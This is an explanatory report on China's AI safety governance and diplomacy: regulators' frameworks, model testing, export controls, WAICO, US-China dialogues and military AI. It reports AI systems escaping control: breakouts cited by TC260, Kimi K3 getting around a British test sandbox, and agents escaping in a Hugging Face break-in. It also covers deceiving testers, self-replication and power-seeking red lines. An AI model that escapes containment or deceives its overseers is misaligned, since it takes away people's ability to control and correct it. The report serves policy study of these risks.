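TC260 warned in 2024 that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 version explains that models learn dual-use knowledge in training, and that terrorists could get more of it from models that search outside documents while answering. One proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data, but this would not stop a model from looking the information up. The same version proposes circuit breakers and one-click controls to guard against loss of control in "extreme situations". In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator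 had again flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

The grading scheme, introduced in 2.0, is based on how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An agent that helps to run a power grid would therefore need stricter handling than an equally capable one that plans holidays. TC260 leaves the details to each sector's regulators. Ten days after publishing 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, and grading was still on its list of drafting priorities in April 2026.

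### From principles to instructions

Agents have received the most specific follow-up. In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines for them, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from the damage, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software flaws. Guidelines are a weaker instrument than the departmental rules that govern chatbots.

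OpenClaw, an agent that users can install themselves, spread quickly in China early in 2026, giving officials a practical reason to hurry. AI Safety in China describes warnings from the industry ministry in February and the national cyber emergency team in March, followed by a Ministry of State Security guide nicknamed the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted instructions for installing, using and removing the software. The warnings mostly concerned leaked data, malicious plug-ins and misunderstood commands. These are much more ordinary problems than an AI seizing power, but controls over permissions and shutdown would matter in both cases.

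TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. In September 2025, the committee had published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents.

### What the leaders say

The Party's Central Committee put the subject on the national agenda at its July 2024 plenum, when it called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appears in a passage on public security, near food safety and biosecurity. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that July Premier Li Qiang said humanity should always control AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

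Xi repeated the point in July 2026, at the first World AI Conference he had attended. He said AI should "always remain under human control" and that authorities should pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks. Those are two of TC260's three risk classes, so the Party's top leader now uses the technical committee's terms. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled in English *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay describes frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion as a possible threat to human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

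Other official assessments have treated the risk as less urgent. In a 2025 report, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, acknowledged that AGI could lead to loss of control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. The ranking does not contradict Xi, since one can believe an outcome would be terrible and still spend this year's money on fraud and data leaks. The report also predates the most serious behaviour that TC260 cites in version 3.0, the break-outs into real outside systems. Still, the ranking is probably a better guide than the speeches to how officials have divided their attention so far. When the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security in September 2026, he was worried that American models could endanger Chinese infrastructure.

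There is little sign of public pressure for more caution. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos notes that its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the general population. The question was also about AI products in general, and people who like these products may still fear a system that nobody can switch off.

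### The safety institute and the research groups

China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts presented in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and CAICT. It gives foreign governments and scientists a point of contact, and its members can test models in their own laboratories.

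Unlike CnAISDA, the UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and leading companies give it access to models before release. CnAISDA has no comparable central testing staff and no known right to examine Chinese models before release. Public findings on how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could hack came from British and American officials.

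The member institutions and universities do much of China's technical work. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Beijing-based Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. BAAI, a research institute supported by the city of Beijing, builds evaluation tools and hosts an annual conference where Chinese developers meet foreign safety researchers.

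Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University developed a training method that scores a model's answers separately for helpfulness and harm, so that a dangerous answer does not score well just because it is helpful. The group's *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training can be shallow. When researchers trained an aligned model further, it tended to drift back towards its earlier behaviour, and the tendency was stronger in larger models. This matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

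### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a body close to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work and study frontier risks. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents.

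Little public evidence shows whether the companies have complied. The pledges carry no penalty and set no pass mark, so a company could test a model, find serious weaknesses, release it anyway and arguably keep its word. An opinion article on Just Security cites US government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. More recently, some companies have become more careful. AI Safety in China reported in autumn 2026 that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot's Kimi had begun to curb help with cyberattacks.

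### What tests of Chinese models have found

Concordia AI runs a public risk monitor that tests Chinese and foreign models for dangers in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It measures both what a model can do and how safely it behaves, because capable models with weak safeguards pose the greatest risk. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the monitor on 19 July, and in August reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes to the test rather than to the models.

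CAICT expanded its own benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but its published results have been much narrower. Those for 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding models, and those for early 2026 cover agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many of them could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The CAC's pre-launch test checks only what a model writes, so a model may pass it and still carry out such tasks when used as an agent.

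The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in two ways. The first used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Chrome, and measured how far a model could get in turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

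The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into completely. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. On average, K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. They noted that their network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result overstates K3's chances against a well-run company.

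K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare ability, but the public versions of those models have their safeguards on. The Straits Times reported that K3 also got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August.

### The open-weight dilemma

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can weaken or remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily inspect them.

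The government has strategic reasons to accept the risk. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open release makes up for some of China's shortage of computing power because developers around the world improve the models for free. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to published models. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run them offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use the largest models in a way that threatens China, and that the United States does but already has better models. This argument is reasonable for rival states but less convincing for criminals, who can rent computers and may need only one successful attack.

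Several Chinese scholars want to divide models into tiers. Chen Bing of Nankai University would have developers file basic open models with the authorities, require security assessments and export controls for frontier models, and in principle keep technology vital to national security closed. Huang Li would forbid publishing any weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. In the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank.

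### The draft export controls and Kimi K3

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology then published a milder proposal, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. It would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core" data and restrict exports of those trained on "important" data, whatever the model's size.

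The draft also sets numerical thresholds for large models. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, lists three: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capabilities among the world's top ten. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) describes models above 2 trillion parameters as restricted. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% above that threshold, and its ranking of third in the world in July would also have put it in the top ten.

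K3 would still be available, because Moonshot published its weights on 27 July and the draft does not cover technology that is already public. For a future Moonshot model of the same size, the treatment would depend on how it reached foreign users. The Ministry of Commerce explained the main cases to Xinhua.

| What Moonshot does with a new model above the threshold | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
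| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | No export licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Installs an unpublished copy on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

The table shows how little the draft does about misuse of open models. Selling a model's weights privately to one foreign bank would need an ordinary licence, while publishing the same weights worldwide would need only an automatic one. The rules make more sense as protection for valuable technology, although the ministry also says it wants to prevent loss of control and improper proliferation. CNAS saw the draft as a possible shift away from open weights, whereas the newsletter AI Safety in China called it "not the end of open weight". The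 automatic licence supports the newsletter's reading for now, but it would give officials a procedure for open releases that they could later make stricter.

Separately, under the two ministries' announcement, companies have had to register since 16 October before they sell listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Registration is not a licence, and the duty lasts only until the revised catalogue takes effect. According to Yuyuan Tantian, by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December.

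## What does China seek from other countries on AI?

Chinese diplomats want governments to agree on AI rules at the United Nations and in other bodies where developing countries have influence, and they want the United States to stop restricting technology sales to China. They also want a way to work with Washington on handling dangerous AI incidents. China supports a ban on AI weapons, but one so narrow that it probably wouldn't cover China's own military projects.

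### The United Nations route

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme of Chinese-backed infrastructure. The initiative says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and calls for human control, testing based on risk and a larger role for developing countries. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI, a complaint about the chip controls the United States had introduced a year earlier.

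In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries get the skills, data and computing power to use AI. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. The resolution is not binding and provides no funding.

The follow-up has been modest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) describes a "Group of Friends" on capacity-building that China and Zambia set up in December 2024. Over 70 countries and international organisations sent representatives to its second meeting, in May 2025. That month the Foreign Ministry also held a week-long workshop at Tsinghua University for 37 people from 35 developing countries. Such training can teach officials something about regulation, but it does not provide their countries with data centres.

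The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, was more ambitious about safety. AI Safety in China counts 13 proposals, including a system for sharing information about threats, safety guidelines for open-source developers, and testing platforms whose results several countries would accept. A Chinese developer could then test a model once and use the results in many markets. The plan also backed the UN's international scientific panel on AI and its regular dialogue between governments. But it came out under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and no agency took public responsibility for carrying it out.

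Unlike the first plan, a second one in July 2026 had the backing of ministries. The NDRC, the planning ministry, issued it with other departments. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists measures on data, computing power, open-source communities, applications and training. These measures would do more to spread the use of AI, especially Chinese AI, than to make it safer.

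### A new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. The United States did not sign, and Western countries largely stayed away. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, although WAICO is not a UN body.

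The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. Nothing made public suggests that it can inspect a model, set binding rules or penalise a member. Governments normally have to ratify a treaty of this kind after signing it, and by early December there was apparently no announcement that the agreement had entered into force.

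China presents WAICO as a service to poorer countries. The offer has appeal because most countries have no frontier laboratory, cannot afford to rely on the most expensive American models and had little part in writing the existing rules. In DigiChina's forum on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer says she thinks this makes WAICO more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, few of which did well. Johanna Costigan points out in the same forum that Chinese promises to protect developing countries from exclusion probably matter more to those countries' leaders than to officials in Washington.

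Critics see WAICO as a Chinese-led bloc. Schaefer calls it a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to push developing countries towards Chinese models, chips and cloud services. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes WAICO's purpose as counterbalancing the United States in shaping global AI norms. Costigan doubts that China would put its promises of diversity ahead of its own politics. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. Beijing seems very unlikely to support that project.

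Both descriptions can be true, since a country may get cheap and useful AI from an organisation that also increases its dependence on China. Membership figures suggest that many governments have noticed this risk of dependence. More than 140 countries co-sponsored a UN resolution that required nothing of them, but only 28 joined China in WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. WAICO would look more like a service to its members if it helped them run any model they chose, and more like a bloc if its help came only with Chinese products. It has done too little so far to judge which it will be. China may find it easier to supply models than computing power, which its own laboratories are short of.

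### What China signs at AI summits

China has also taken part in the series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

| Meeting or text | Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Shared thresholds for severe risks | Did not sign | Signed |
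| Paris statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Outside testing and shared incident alerts | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China has signed the texts about general principles and development, but not the two that came closest to outside scrutiny of its models. This is limited evidence that it opposes scrutiny. Only six countries signed the Paris Call, according to The Next Web, and it promised outside testing only "where appropriate". China's 2025 plan also called for shared testing and threat information. The Chinese government may object less to scrutiny than to joining a scheme that others designed.

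In Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods with the United States, but warns that China would not accept being drawn passively into frameworks defined by Washington alone.

### Talks with the United States, 2023 to 2025

Xi and President Biden agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held them in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led for China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that the Americans came to discuss national security and technical risk,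 while China treated AI partly as a subject that could steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had.

The main result came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This did not rule out AI in the systems that support the decision. Either country could still use a model to detect incoming missiles from satellite data, and a false warning could be disastrous even if a human made the final choice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants China and the United States to agree on more detailed red lines and then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

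The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for about two years.

### The 2026 agreements

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart intergovernmental talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the plan but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists, and thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

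AI talks between China and the United States took four months to begin. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI on 20 September, during trade negotiations in New York.

Four days later, China's Ministry of Commerce described the 2026 talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials, rather than trade negotiators, had run the Geneva talks, which a centre at Fudan University still counts as the first round between the two governments. The new arrangement has more senior people in charge, but it also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and chips,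 where either side could use it as leverage.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called it artificial intelligence throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised faster work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

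The incident channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose OpenAI's escaped agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead. Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to American computers and might reasonably have suspected the US government. Through the channel, Washington could have quickly explained what had happened and helped the company stop the attack.

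For this to work, American officials would first have to hear from OpenAI about the escape, decide that it was serious enough to report and know whom to call. Chinese officials would then have to believe them. The governments have publicly settled little of this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what the other side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, warns that without shared criteria one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. An honest warning would also reveal something about a company's models and a country's weaknesses, so both governments have a motive to report late.

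### Did the November round take place?

Bessent expected the next round to coincide with the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would share methods for testing models and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a date for a separate session.

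Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

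There is no public sign that the formal dialogue met. On 24 November, the law professor Gilad Abiri still described it in Caixin as set for November and did not mention a session. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, but by early December they had apparently not published a meeting record, a joint text or any rules for the incident channel.

The one reported result came on 20 November, when Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, saying first that it covered "any military decisions" and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would require a person to take part when a drone chooses a target, while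 the second might require only that a general order the campaign in which the drone flies. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Their next chance to do so is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The scientists' red lines

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on more detailed limits than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading researchers together since 2023, including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

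- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help someone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines

The last line is the hardest to enforce, because a model that can deceive its testers may pass the test for deception. A regulator would also need numbers or examples to apply the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious".

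The group met again in Shanghai in July 2025. In its statement, it asked developers to show that their systems were safe and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. It also said that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control, a danger that its earlier statements had mostly placed in the future. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, so the group has some access to Chinese policymakers, but it cannot bind them. Neither government has adopted the list.

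### Military AI and "intelligentized warfare"

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation added engines and armour, and "informatization" connected sensors, commanders and weapons through networks. In the third stage, "intelligentized warfare", AI would perform many of the tasks inside those networks. Software might find a ship in satellite images, predict its course, recommend an attack and coordinate a drone swarm to carry it out. The Chinese government said in a 2019 defence white paper that war was already moving in this direction.

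PLA writers expect the side that understands the battlefield and decides faster to win. Every pause for a person's approval gives up some of the speed that the army wants from AI. But commanders also have reasons to keep human control. They don't want weapons that misidentify targets or start a wider war, and the Party wants every weapon under its command.

For years, China has taken part in UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper for those talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable types and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable type. The table applies them to an armed drone that chooses its own targets but which an operator can call back.

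| Condition | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission | Probably not, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it can tell soldiers from civilians |
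| Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what humans expect | No, unless it keeps learning during the mission |

On the usual reading, China's proposal bans only weapons that meet all five conditions, so the recall button alone makes this drone lawful. The drone could even count as "acceptable", a category for weapons that people can suspend at any time and that comply with the laws of war. The case is harder if an enemy jams the radio link, because the operator then cannot recall the drone. China could still argue that the drone's designers had provided a way to stop it.

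The definition would ban very little, since few commanders would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that killed regardless of the target. Its defenders can argue that major military powers are more likely to support a narrow ban, and that countries could widen it later. China also called its list open-ended. But most of the current dispute is about weapons like this drone, which the proposal does not restrict.

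China has been similarly cautious elsewhere. In December 2023 it abstained when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. It signed a general call for responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, but declined to endorse the more detailed document that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. At the next conference in that series, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on military AI, but China and the United States did not.
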